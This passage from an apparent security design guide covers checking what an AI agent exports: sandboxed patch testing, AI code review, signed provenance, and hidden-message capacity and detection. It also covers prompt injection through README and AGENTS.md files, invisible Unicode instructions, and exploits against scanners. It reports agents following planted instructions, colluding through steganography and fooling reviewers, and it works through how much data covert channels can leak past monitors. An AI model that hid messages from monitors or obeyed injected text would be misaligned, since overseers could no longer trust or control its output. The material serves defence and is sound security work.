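Running the patched program can reveal faults that reading it misses, but it can also execute any harmful code the program contains. The gate should therefore build and test the patch on a fresh virtual machine that it deletes afterwards. The machine needs the approved packages and test invoices with invented names and bank details, but it should have no passwords or internet access.

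Some coding products provide part of this. GitHub runs its cloud agent in a temporary environment behind a firewall. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud agent has no internet access by default, but the scripts that set up its environment do. If a setup script installs a malicious package, the package's install script could use that connection. The invoice company can avoid this on its own test machine by copying the approved packages onto the machine before starting it.

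The disposable machine can run the patch before anyone has reviewed it, because the machine holds nothing worth stealing. The company's normal build server holds passwords and can access other systems, so it should run the patch only after the review is complete.

The gate should run the original tests as well as any the agent added or changed. An agent that misunderstands the task can write the same mistake into the program and its test, and the test will then pass. A stronger check for this patch is to run the old and new versions on the same invoices and compare every total. If the fault concerned credit notes, only the totals for suppliers with credit notes should change.

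The gate should make this comparison from outside the machine, because code under test runs alongside the tests and could cause them to report success. Faking the right totals is harder if the code cannot access the expected ones.

The gate can also monitor what the program does when it runs. This works poorly as a general malware test. When Packj ran packages and recorded sensitive behaviour, it flagged nearly two-thirds of the ordinary ones. But Packj was testing unfamiliar packages, whereas the company knows that its invoice reader should only read one folder and write one file. If the program tries to open another folder or contact an unexpected address, the gate can hold the patch without determining whether the attempt was malicious.

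Tests show how the program behaved with certain inputs, on one machine, on one day. As with documents, harmful code may run only on a particular date or, in this case, for a particular supplier number, and some malware stays inactive if it detects a test environment. More test invoices will find more ordinary bugs, but they are unlikely to meet a condition that someone chose so that the tests would miss it.

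### Reviewing the difference

A reviewer can judge whether the patch makes sense for the task, which the earlier checks mostly cannot do. The reviewer may be a person or an AI model, and AI reviewers now find many flaws that rule-based tools miss. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) reports a test on deliberately vulnerable Python projects in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly three times as high as Semgrep, the best rule-based tool. Pellew and Raza work for a company that sells a competing scanner, which came first on their preferred measure.

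In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test that more closely resembles an export gate. They gave reviewers pull requests that introduced a security flaw or left one in place, many of which they made by undoing all or part of a real security fix. They recorded whether each reviewer blocked the change and whether it identified the actual flaw. PRGuard is their own system.

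| Reviewer | Flawed changes blocked | Actual flaw identified | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 | 54 of 63 | 5 of 50 |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 | 52 of 63 | 4 of 50 |
| CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer | 24 of 31 | 16 of 31 | 0 of 6 |
| CodeQL | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 | Not reported |

The rows cover different sets of changes, so they do not form a ranking. On the 31 changes that CodeRabbit reviewed, PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. That comparison may favour PRGuard, because PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

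A reviewer needs to block a bad patch for the right reason, because the agent will fix whatever the reviewer complained about and submit the patch again. In one case, a change let users of one project open saved work from another, but CodeRabbit blocked it because of an unrelated problem with how the software displayed secrets. If the developer had fixed only that problem, the next review might have passed the change with the serious flaw still in it.

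PRGuard with GPT-5.5 had the reverse problem. It identified the flaw in 54 changes but blocked only 43, so at least 11 would have gone through with an accurate warning attached. A gate should hold a patch for any security finding, even one the reviewer rates as minor, although this will cause more false alarms.

Reviewers also need to see code outside the patch. Chen and colleagues tested both PRGuard models on 12 changes that lacked a necessary protection. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5.5 blocked one and DeepSeek blocked none. The complete system, which also retrieves related code from the rest of the repository, blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. CodeRabbit found none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files. The gate should therefore give its reviewer a read-only copy of the whole repository. Even this may not be enough, since a Codex agent with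 unrestricted access to the repository found none of three flaws that required comparing separate parts of the code.

AI reviews vary from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues repeated 44 reviews, the verdict changed in up to a quarter of them. An agent could therefore get a refused patch approved by resubmitting it with trivial changes. The gate can limit the attempts for each task and send the patch to a person when the agent reaches the limit.

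Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help, because they can share blind spots and agree on something false. *The End of Code Review* (2026) acknowledges the risk of shared blind spots, although it argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test disproved it. When the company can test a reported flaw on the disposable machine, the test is better evidence than another opinion.

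A patch can contain text written to influence its reviewer. A comment might state that another part of the program already checks permissions, or instruct an AI reviewer to approve the change. *The End of Code Review* notes that such instructions can also appear in variable names and text strings, so deleting the comments would not remove them all. The reviewer should treat every claim in the patch as unverified, and the gate should not let an AI review overrule a failed check. Human reviewers are less likely to obey a comment, but they may believe it. Invisible characters can also make the code they see differ from the code that runs.

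When a patch passes review, the company knows that a person or program able to understand it found no reason to refuse it. In the tests above, PRGuard still failed to block between a fifth and a third of the flawed changes. Most of the flaws in those tests were real programming mistakes, and an attacker who designed a flaw to escape review would probably succeed more often.

### Signing a record of origin

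After the last check, the gate creates a provenance record, an account of where the patch came from and what happened to it. For the invoice patch, the record contains the hashes of the original repository and the finished patch, the agent and task that produced it, the version and result of every check, and the name of the person who approved it. The gate then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the gate issued the record and that nobody has altered it since.

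GCSB requires agencies to validate the signature on signed data before it leaves a classified domain. One example it gives of an integrity check is confirming that the authority responsible for the release has signed the data. The company's build server can apply the same rule and refuse any patch without a valid record. This prevents an employee or an agent from sending code directly to the server.

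A valid signature does not show that code is harmless. If a malicious patch passes every check, the gate signs it like any other. Similarly, an accurate record for the malicious version of the dependency litellm would have shown who published it and how they built it, but would not have stopped it from stealing credentials. Such a record would help investigators afterwards and show the company which releases contained the package.

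When the company distributes a compiled program, the reviewers read the source code but users run the compiled version, so a compromised build machine could also add code that the reviewers never see. Reproducible builds address this. The developers remove everything that makes one build differ from another, such as the current time or the order in which the computer lists files, so that the same source and tools always produce exactly the same bytes. Two machines under separate control then build the program, and the company compares the hashes of the results.

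If the hashes match, it is unlikely that either machine added anything on its own, so the source code the reviewers read is a reliable guide to the program. But both machines will exactly reproduce any harmful line in the source. If they use the same compromised compiler, they may also add the same hidden code and still produce matching hashes, so it helps if the second machine gets its tools from a different place.

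The signing key needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can make an unchecked patch look approved. It should never enter the agent's sandbox or the disposable machine, where untrusted code runs. A separate service should hold the key and sign a record only after confirming for itself that every required check passed.

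## Finding hidden messages and instructions in text and images

A file can have the right type, match its schema and contain no active content, yet still cause harm. It may hold a message that only an accomplice knows how to read, or text that another AI agent will treat as an instruction. Format checks miss both because the file contains only permitted words, numbers and pictures.

### Why keyword filters miss deliberate leaks

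The simplest check for a leak is to search for text that should not leave. The invoice company knows its library password and its suppliers' bank account numbers, so the gate can look for them in all three files. *Data transfers* (2026), a chapter of the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual, similarly requires staff who export data by hand from secret and top secret systems to check all text for keywords. They must also validate digital signatures and quarantine anything that fails. Their organisation must log every transfer and review these systems' logs in full at least monthly.

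A keyword search catches passwords that a careless agent copies in plain text, but misses encoded ones, such as the credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The gate can undo common encodings and search again, but it can't try every possible encoding. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider pattern filters trivial to deploy but easy to evade, for example by replacing numbers with words.

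A more advanced filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. It can flag sentences that look normal but are statistically odd. However, a capable attacker can still hide information while keeping the text about as predictable as ordinary text.

### Messages hidden in acceptable choices

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of changing the least significant bit of each pixel in an image. The picture looks the same, but a recipient who knows the rule can recover the message. Word choice can also hide a message in text. If "about" and "roughly" suit a sentence equally well, the choice between them can carry one bit.

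Steganography in a file is one kind of covert channel. DST, Australia's defence research organisation, warns that the timing of messages can also carry information between domains, even after a guard has removed everything hidden in their content.

The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data. A guard that handles complex files is therefore unlikely to eliminate leaks and can only reduce how much data a covert channel carries. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a NIST control requires organisations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but it is not in any of NIST's standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems.

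### Calculating what a file could carry

A designer can estimate the maximum amount of hidden information an output could carry without knowing how an attacker would hide it. A choice between two acceptable options can carry one bit, and a choice among *n* can carry log₂ *n* bits. If the choices are independent, their capacities add up. A report with 1,000 independent choices between two equally acceptable options can therefore carry up to 1,000 bits, which is enough to hold a strong 256-bit encryption key.

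The real figure may be lower. If writers normally choose one option 90% of the time, an agent must do the same for its text to look normal, and each choice then carries only about 0.47 bits on average. The gate's design should still assume the full 1,000 bits, because the normal frequencies for a particular report are seldom known.

Suppose the gate standardises 900 of the 1,000 choices, for instance by always using the same spacing, date format and spelling. This leaves 100 bits. One file can no longer carry the key, but three files can carry 300 bits, which is enough.

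A limit of two files would not be safe either. They could carry 200 bits of the key, leaving an attacker to guess only the other 56. Specialised computers have been able to try every combination of 56 bits since the 1990s. Shorter secrets are even harder to protect. A password of 12 random keyboard characters contains about 79 bits, so one standardised file could carry all of it.

The most that can leak is the number of files multiplied by the capacity of each, so volume limits and standardisation reinforce each other. The volume limit has to apply across tasks, since an agent that exports one such report a week could send 5,200 bits in a year. Changing the key regularly also helps. If the company replaces it every two weeks, an accomplice who receives one report a week never gets a whole key while it is still valid, but could still guess the missing part.

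Standardisation and volume limits help against the theft of large databases but do little to stop the theft of one password. The reliable way to protect a password is to keep it out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own key store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for one session, which the company can revoke separately. The invoice company could have a proxy outside the sandbox add the library password to each download request. It could also black out bank details before the invoices enter the sandbox, since the agent doesn't need them to add up spending. The agent does need the prices, so standardisation and volume limits are still necessary.

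### Removing choices from the report

The company can reduce the capacity further by making decisions that it would otherwise leave to the agent. The table gives some examples for a report on 20 suppliers.

| Choice left to the agent | Maximum capacity | How to remove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the 20 suppliers in a table | 61 bits | Sort by supplier number |
| Which five suppliers the text discusses | 14 bits | Always discuss the five largest |
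| Minute of the hour when the report leaves | 6 bits | Release reports at a fixed time |
| Lowest bits of a colour picture, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 3,000,000 bits | Draw the chart again from checked figures |

The picture can hide by far the most data, enough for more than 11,000 keys. Morley explains in *Smudging the invisible ink* that common ways of disrupting hidden data either degrade the picture significantly or may allow someone to recreate the hidden channel. The company can avoid this problem by discarding the agent's chart and drawing a new one from the table of figures. Photographs can't be redrawn this way, so they should stay off the permitted list unless the task needs them.

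For free text, the gate could have an AI model reword every sentence to remove wording choices that fixed rules don't cover. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) found that paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden content to about 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a 256-bit key would need about 85 kilobytes, far more than a short report contains. Rewording had little effect on the answers to algebra problems but reduced performance on a broader test by 8%.

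Agents can also adapt to rewording. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewording cut the recovery of hidden messages between two agents from 98.8% to 45%, but agents whose messages were reworded from the start still learned to communicate. Those agents could learn from repeated exchanges, which is another reason for the gate to return only a few fixed codes. Rewording also changed facts in some of the messages, so the company should keep figures away from the rewording model and insert them afterwards from the checked data.

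Even perfect rewording leaves some capacity for hidden messages, because the agent still chooses which facts to state. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) proves that the capacity left after ideal paraphrasing is at most the entropy of the facts, which measures how unpredictable their selection is. The row about the five suppliers is an example, because rewording can change every sentence about them without hiding which five the agent picked. A report with a fixed outline has less room for hidden messages than an open-ended essay, but it may leave out an unexpected finding that the finance manager would have wanted.

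The strictest rules should apply to files that leave the company, since a hidden message is useless until someone who can decode it sees the file. The suppliers' versions of the report could be short tables with no free text. The manager's version can have more commentary as long as it stays inside the company.

### Detecting hidden data by repeating the work

A gate could also check for statistical signs of a hidden message, but it would need clean text for comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) notes that samples of clean text from language models are hard to obtain, and that it is hard to be sure they are clean.

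The operator of an AI model can also check for hidden messages by repeating the model's calculation on a trusted machine. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, with the help of random numbers. Given the same random numbers, the trusted machine should choose the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues used this to look for a compromised server that leaks a stolen model through its answers. On one model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut the share of information that an attacker could send to below 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

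The two runs do not always match, because small numerical differences between machines can change the result of a close choice. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest responses, depending on the model. Its method therefore combines weak evidence from many responses in a score that starts at 1.

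Suppose that 10% of honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch. At the method's strongest setting, a response with that mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without it halves the score. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

0.10 × 5.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average. It tends to rise if mismatches become more frequent, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1% no matter how long it runs, provided the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up.

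The monitor took a median of 6 to 14 responses to catch attackers who did not know the random numbers. Attackers who did know them could hide data only where the choice between tokens was close. On one model, an attacker who sent about 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 responses. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400, or roughly 30 responses of the test's usual length. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that limiting attackers to such slow leaks may prevent bulk theft without protecting small secrets.

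Repeating the work is less useful to the invoice company. It can reveal that a server changed the model's output, but if the agent itself hides the password, the trusted machine will produce the same text and there will be no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases in which the model leaks its own weights as intended behaviour. The company could still borrow the idea of combining evidence across files, for example by tracking how often an agent's reports need unusual corrections to spacing or characters.

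### Text that instructs the next agent

An artifact can also carry instructions to an agent that reads it later. An agent with access to email or a command line may act on a paragraph that looks harmless to a person. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that sets up a popular project for its user. The project's README, the file that introduces it, contains an instruction for AI tools to download and run a program. The assistant reads this line as part of its task and follows it.

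Malware scanners are unlikely to help, because the README is ordinary text. Anthropic warns that a connection to GitHub can pass malware checks and still load a poisoned README into Claude's context. Investigators may find little afterwards, because the log records only an authorised action by the agent.

Coding agents are more likely to follow instructions in some files than in others. They look for instruction files with particular names, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, in the folder where they are working. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led a coding agent to try to install a known malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

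Nobody knew how the instruction file had got into the Downloads folder. Forever showed that a website could have put it there, because a web page can save a file to that folder without a click or the user's approval. Operating systems require approval before they run a downloaded program, but this check doesn't apply to an instruction file, which is only text. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted if the user has worked there before.

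In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of Forever's attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute. Codex first changed its own computer-wide settings so the attacker's command would also run in later sessions on other projects. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code that presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. The change would have sent the user's login token to an attacker, and Claude followed the file's instructions about half the time.

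Forever sells protection against such attacks, and the evidence of their real use comes from a single customer. Its argument that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch is also debatable, since an agent could ask the user before obeying a new instruction file in a folder that websites can write to. But the tests do show that plain text can lead to code execution. In the invoice example, the instruction file would come from the company's own agent. If the agent's patch adds an AGENTS.md, every developer's agent may obey it, so the gate should treat instruction files as settings and refuse them.

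An agent can take instructions from any text it reads, including the finance manager's report, so refusing files by name is not enough. Anthropic also warns that when one agent delegates work to others, it may trust their answers more than a web page because they come from inside the system, even though the answers may repeat text from that page. The invoice agent's report therefore deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy invoice that went into it.

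Investigating an attack can spread it, so Anthropic's staff added a distinctive string to their Slack discussion of the phishing prompt. Such a string can reveal that an agent has read a message, but it does not stop the agent from following instructions in the text. The invoice company should keep refused files, and the logs that quote them, where its agents cannot search.

### Characters that people cannot see

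Instructions can be written in characters that don't appear on the screen. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes such characters to control how text behaves. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found that 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Some of these may be visible in other programs, so text that looks normal in one editor may still contain hidden characters.

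Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would obey invisible instructions. He added them to trivia questions, where they told the model to give a particular wrong answer. How often the models complied depended on the conditions:

| Conditions | Answers that followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| No tools and no hint about the hidden text | At most 1.1% |
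| A tool for running code, but no hint | 0–11% |
| A tool and an explanation of the encoding | Up to 98–100% in the most susceptible cases |

The tool helped because it let the model write a short program to decode the characters. An attacker who controls only one document usually cannot also supply the hints, so the figures without hints are closer to an ordinary attack. But an agent that exports several files could put hidden text in one and the hints in another. The tested models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are older than those companies now use, and newer models may behave differently.

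Invisible characters can mislead human reviewers too. Graves mentions an earlier attack, Trojan Source, in which Boucher and Anderson used characters that control the direction of text. These characters exist so that languages such as Arabic and English can share a line. In source code, they can make a program appear in a different order from the one the computer reads. A reviewer might see a security check that looks like part of the program, but the computer treats it as a comment.

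The gate can find all such characters by checking each character's number against a permitted list. It should refuse any file in the patch that adds an invisible or direction-changing character, because correcting a sum does not require one. It should also refuse function and package names containing letters that look like those of another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а".

The report needs more flexible rules. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage text in some Indian scripts and break some emoji. The company can allow those characters where the language needs them and refuse them everywhere else. The gate should flag any removal, since a run of invisible characters in an English report is unlikely to be an accident.

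### Stripping, labelling and restricting

Visible instructions are harder to remove because they use the same words as legitimate text. A legitimate report on a software update, for example, may tell its reader to install a package. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source detector on 8,276 attacks that he had not used to design it. Its pattern rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler ones.

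Detectors do worse when the attacker knows how they work. In a small test, Munirathinam adapted 20 attacks to one of his detectors, and the detector's success rate fell from 95% to zero. When he adapted 20 attacks to another detector, a system combining it with others still caught them all. Those attacks targeted only that detector, so an attacker who studied the whole system might do better. He also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested more than half the time.

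Labelling keeps the text's content and tells the next agent where it came from. A method called spotlighting puts markers around outside text or changes its form so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The model can still ignore the difference, and Dehghantanha concludes that such separation helps but is not yet reliable. FIDES, a 2025 system from Microsoft Research, labels everything the agent reads for secrecy and trustworthiness. Software outside the model can then use the labels to block an action, such as sending an email based on an untrusted file. Blocking actions this way is safer because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but the labels have to stay with the text when someone copies it into another document.

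Restricting what the AI reading a file can do limits the damage when the other defences fail. If the office assistant that searches the shared drive can only read files and answer questions, it can't follow a hidden instruction to email the invoices. The assistant can still be misled into giving its user a false answer, and it is less useful without email.

Restrictions are necessary even for models that resist most attacks. Anthropic reports that in one test, single prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An agent that can keep submitting new versions of a report gets many attempts, so the gate should limit how many versions it can submit.

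The invoice company can combine the three. The gate removes invisible characters and blocks instruction files, because these rules are exact and rarely affect legitimate work. It uses a detector to choose passages for a person to read, and marks every report as the work of an agent that read outside documents. Inside the company, agents that read these reports cannot send messages or run commands without approval. The company cannot control its suppliers' agents, which is another reason to send suppliers short tables with no free text.

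## Protecting the inspection software from the files it opens

A filter has to open a file to check it, so every filter is also a receiving program and is more exposed than most. The finance manager's copy of Word opens only reports that have passed the gate, while the gate's virus scanner opens everything the agent submits, including the files it rejects. A scanner also has to parse many formats, and it often runs with high privileges because it needs to read other programs' files. If a malformed file makes the scanner run an attacker's code, that code has the scanner's privileges.

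The Australian Signals Directorate calls attacks on the guard itself second-order threats. The attacker first weakens or disrupts the guard, then brings in malware or takes out secrets. Third-order threats reach the guard through supporting systems, such as its logs, clocks and login service. Extra checks can make the guard easier to attack. Everfox points out that examining a PDF in more detail takes more complicated code, which may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take over the checker.

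### Break-ins through inspection software

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that checks a company's email for spam and malware. In May 2023, Barracuda announced a flaw in the module that first screens incoming attachments (Barracuda, 2023). An attacker could take over the appliance by sending it a malicious attachment, even if the recipient never opened it.

In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) traced the attacks back to 10 October 2022, more than seven months before Barracuda discovered them. They investigated for Mandiant, a security firm Barracuda had hired, and attribute the attacks with high confidence to spies working for China. The attackers searched the appliances for data to steal and sometimes moved on into the victim's network. Almost a third of the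 affected organisations were government agencies.

Barracuda patched all its appliances the day after it found the flaw, but the patch did not remove attackers who were already inside. They changed their malware, added new ways to stay on the appliances, and within days were targeting victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June Barracuda repeated its advice to replace every compromised appliance. Tech Newsday's *Barracuda asks customers to replace vulnerable Email Security Gateway* (2023) reports Barracuda's estimate that about 5% of active appliances were affected. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868* reports that the FBI also urged immediate replacement. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, passed on the same advice in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) and added a note for customers who had managed the appliance through privileged company accounts. A gate's administrator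 accounts should therefore not give access to any other system.

GitLab is software for storing and reviewing code, and many organisations run it on their own servers. It passed uploaded pictures to ExifTool, a third-party program, to strip their metadata and protect privacy. According to GitLab's *Action needed by self-managed customers in response to CVE-2021-22205* (2021), ExifTool did not validate the pictures properly, so an attacker could run commands on the server. GitLab released a fix on 14 April 2021. In September it raised the vulnerability's severity rating to the maximum of 10 after learning that an attacker did not need an account.

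Many organisations had still not installed the fix by then. Rapid7's *GitLab Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution CVE-2021-22205 Exploited in the Wild* (2021) examined just under 60,000 GitLab installations visible from the internet at the end of October. Half lacked the fix, 21% had it, and it was unclear whether the rest did. Attackers had reportedly been using the flaw since June or July. The vulnerability database GCVE shows that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 3 November and knew of its use in ransomware attacks.

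Installing updates promptly would have protected most GitLab servers, but Barracuda's customers had no update to install for seven months. A gate therefore needs both fast updates for known flaws and containment for unknown ones.

ClamAV is an open-source virus scanner that the UAE Cyber Security Council describes as widely used in email systems, gateways and storage servers. A flaw in its PDF scanning was announced in June 2025. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-20260 Detail*, a malformed PDF would probably crash the scanner and might let an attacker run code with the scanner's privileges, although nobody had proved this. MITRE's *ClamAV PDF Scanning Buffer Overflow Vulnerability* (2025) rates the severity at 9.8. A crash alone can release a harmful file if the gate does not hold files when a scanner fails.

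In March 2026, ClamAV (2026) fixed an error in its handling of web pages that could also crash the scanner. Its next three security releases, in July, August and November, fixed another 25 listed flaws. ClamAV says ten of these let crafted input write outside the memory reserved for it or otherwise corrupt memory. Most of the others could crash the scanner, trap it in a loop or use up its storage.

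Some of these flaws had been in ClamAV since 2004 or 2005. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with Anthropic, found three of them, and an automated tool from the Chinese company Tencent found two. Closed products may contain as many unpublished flaws, so the count doesn't show that ClamAV is worse than its competitors. The discoveries suggest that serious mistakes can go unnoticed in old inspection code for decades, and that automated tools are getting better at finding them. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC gives AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses as one reason for its new cross-domain guidance.

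A capable agent could search for such flaws too, because anyone can read ClamAV's code. The invoice company can avoid telling its agent which scanner the gate uses, but the Australian Signals Directorate considers secrecy not enough on its own.

Inspection software can also fail without an attacker. Digital Catapult's *Configured Things enables secure cross-domain data exchange, using CHERIoT for configuration management* cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when bad data triggered a bug in security software and crashed Windows computers worldwide.

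### Fewer formats and safer parsers

Supporting fewer formats reduces the code that a hostile file can reach. The table sorts ClamAV's 25 flaws from July to November 2026 by the part of the scanner that contained them.

| Code with the flaw | Flaws | Does the invoice gate need this code? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and installers | 9 | No |
| Archive formats other than ZIP | 5 | No |
| Disk images, help files, email and PDF | 6 | No |
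| Older Office format | 2 | No, if the gate refuses macros and embedded files |
| ZIP archives | 2 | Yes, because .docx files are ZIP archives |
| Logging | 1 | Yes |

A scanner that handled only the company's permitted formats would have avoided 22 of the 25. It would also recognise less malware, but this matters little when the gate refuses the other formats.

Checking the file's name does not achieve this because, as Wiz's *CVE-2021-22205* explains, ExifTool ignores the extension and chooses a parser from the file's content. The GitLab flaw was in ExifTool's code for DjVu, a format for scanned documents that few people upload as pictures. GitLab's *CVE-2021-22205* offered a temporary patch for customers who could not upgrade immediately. Judging by its file name, the patch allowed metadata removal only for TIFF and JPEG pictures. The invoice company should switch off the parsers it does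 not need. If a product does not allow this, a small type check should run first, so that the scanner opens only files that appear to be in a permitted format.

The remaining parsers should be hard to corrupt. Much of the world's older parsing code is written in C and C++, which allow a program to write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker may be able to use such a mistake to run code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes or stop the program when one occurs, but they do not prevent infinite loops or errors in the parser's rules. Rewriting an old parser also takes time and may introduce new bugs.

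A program that mixes Rust with C also keeps some of the risks of C. One of the flaws that ClamAV fixed in November was in how its Rust code passed log messages to its C code. The C code could treat text from an attacker as formatting instructions, which could crash the scanner or reveal or corrupt its memory. The flaw affected versions from 0.105.0 onwards. Companies that ask whether a scanner uses Rust should also ask which parts are written in other languages.

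Formal verification goes further than memory safety. Developers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program follows it for every possible input. For a parser, they might prove that it never reads beyond the end of the file and accepts only files that match the schema. The proof covers only what the specification states, so a verified parser will still accept a dangerous link if the schema permits it. Proofs also take specialist work, so they are much better suited to the company's three-column CSV file or the simple intermediate format for its report than to Word.

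Special processors can make existing code safer without a full rewrite. CHERI, a technology from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, makes the processor enforce limits on which memory each part of a program may use. A gate could use it to let a picture library read one picture and nothing else, even if the library contains a flaw. This would help with third-party code like ExifTool, which companies usually have to trust because they can't examine all of it.

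The British company Configured Things built a demonstration system that checks configuration data from a network before other software may use it. The system uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices. Digital Catapult helped run the programme that supported this work, so its account is naturally favourable. The hardware was still pre-release, so for now the invoice company would have to rely on safer languages and on separating its filters from everything else.

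### A fresh environment for each file

Isolating each filter limits what an attacker gains from a flaw that nobody has found yet. The filter should run in an environment that contains nothing of value except the filter itself and one file. It needs permission only to read that file and write one result. It should not have administrator privileges, a password or access to other files, so that an attacker who takes it over gets none of these.

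The environment can be a separate process, a container or a virtual machine. A process starts quickly but shares the operating system with other processes, so a flaw in the operating system may let an attacker out. A virtual machine has its own operating system and provides a stronger barrier, but it takes longer to start. Anthropic made the same trade-off in its products, which run code in a container, a light sandbox or a full virtual machine depending on the user and the risk.

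Suppose a virtual machine takes 20 seconds to start and each file goes through four filters, each in a new virtual machine. The invoice company's three files need 12 starts, which take four minutes, an acceptable delay for a monthly report. A company that exports 10,000 files a day would need 40,000 starts, which take about 222 hours. To keep up, it would have to start at least ten virtual machines at a time, so it might use them only for the most complicated formats.

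After each file, the gate should destroy the environment and create the next one from a clean copy that no filter can change. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this reset between sessions for any component that processes complex data. It also says guards should prevent an attacker from persisting after a break-in, check their own software when they start, and never process data while someone is changing their configuration.

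The Barracuda attackers kept their access by altering the software on the appliances, which is why customers had to replace the hardware even after the patch. If the gateway had screened every attachment in a new environment, the attackers would have had to break in again for each email and could have seen only that email.

Commercial guards offer versions of this. Everfox's appliance can start a separate process for each item and clear its memory afterwards, or clear it only after a set period. The second option is faster, but a hostile file can then affect every later file until the next reset. A customer with two appliances can reset one while the other keeps working. The appliance also monitors its main components and stops processing if any change.

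A reset does not repair the flaw, so the same file can exploit it again if the agent resubmits it. A reset also cannot undo anything the file did beforehand. The filters therefore still need to be cut off from the network, and later filters have to check an earlier filter's output the same way they would check the agent's.

A filter without network access is harder to update. Many scanners download new malware signatures several times a day, and some send suspicious files to the vendor's servers for analysis, but an isolated filter can do neither. The invoice company can download updates on a separate machine, verify their digital signatures, add them to the clean copy and test it. Every new environment then starts with the latest version. ClamAV had three security releases in less than five months of 2026, so the company has to do this routinely.

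Isolation also makes filters harder to monitor. When companies asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring. Administrators can collect event logs, but only afterwards. In a gate, a reset also destroys the traces of an attack, so the gate should keep the file that caused a crash, along with the filter's version and the time.

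Log4Shell and the ClamAV logging flaw both arose when a program logged text from an attacker. Filters should therefore log fixed codes, numbers and hashes where possible, and leave the file's text in quarantine.

### Simple final checks in hardware

Software isolation depends on the operating system and the software that manages the virtual machines, both of which have flaws. A guard can avoid relying on them by doing its last structural check in hardware. Everfox's verifier, which sits between the converter and the builder, is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

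The building server never receives the original file. An attacker may use a malformed Word document to take over the first server, but can then send the building server only data that fits the simple structure. The FPGA runs no ordinary program that an attacker could replace. Its designers can still make a mistake in the circuits, although a small set of fixed rules is easier to test thoroughly than a Word parser.

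Hardware handles complicated formats badly. Tutin, writing for the security company Glasswall, acknowledges that relying on hardware alone can limit the processing of complex data and make a product less usable. Glasswall therefore converts files in software and uses FPGAs to verify the result. Both companies sell such products, so they have little reason to exaggerate this limitation.

The chip can also be awkward to operate. Everfox's verifier does not produce logs, so when it drops invalid data, the servers on either side have to record that something went wrong. Changing the rules on the first version requires physical access to the device. The second version has a cryptographically protected management interface, which is more convenient but gives attackers another component to target.

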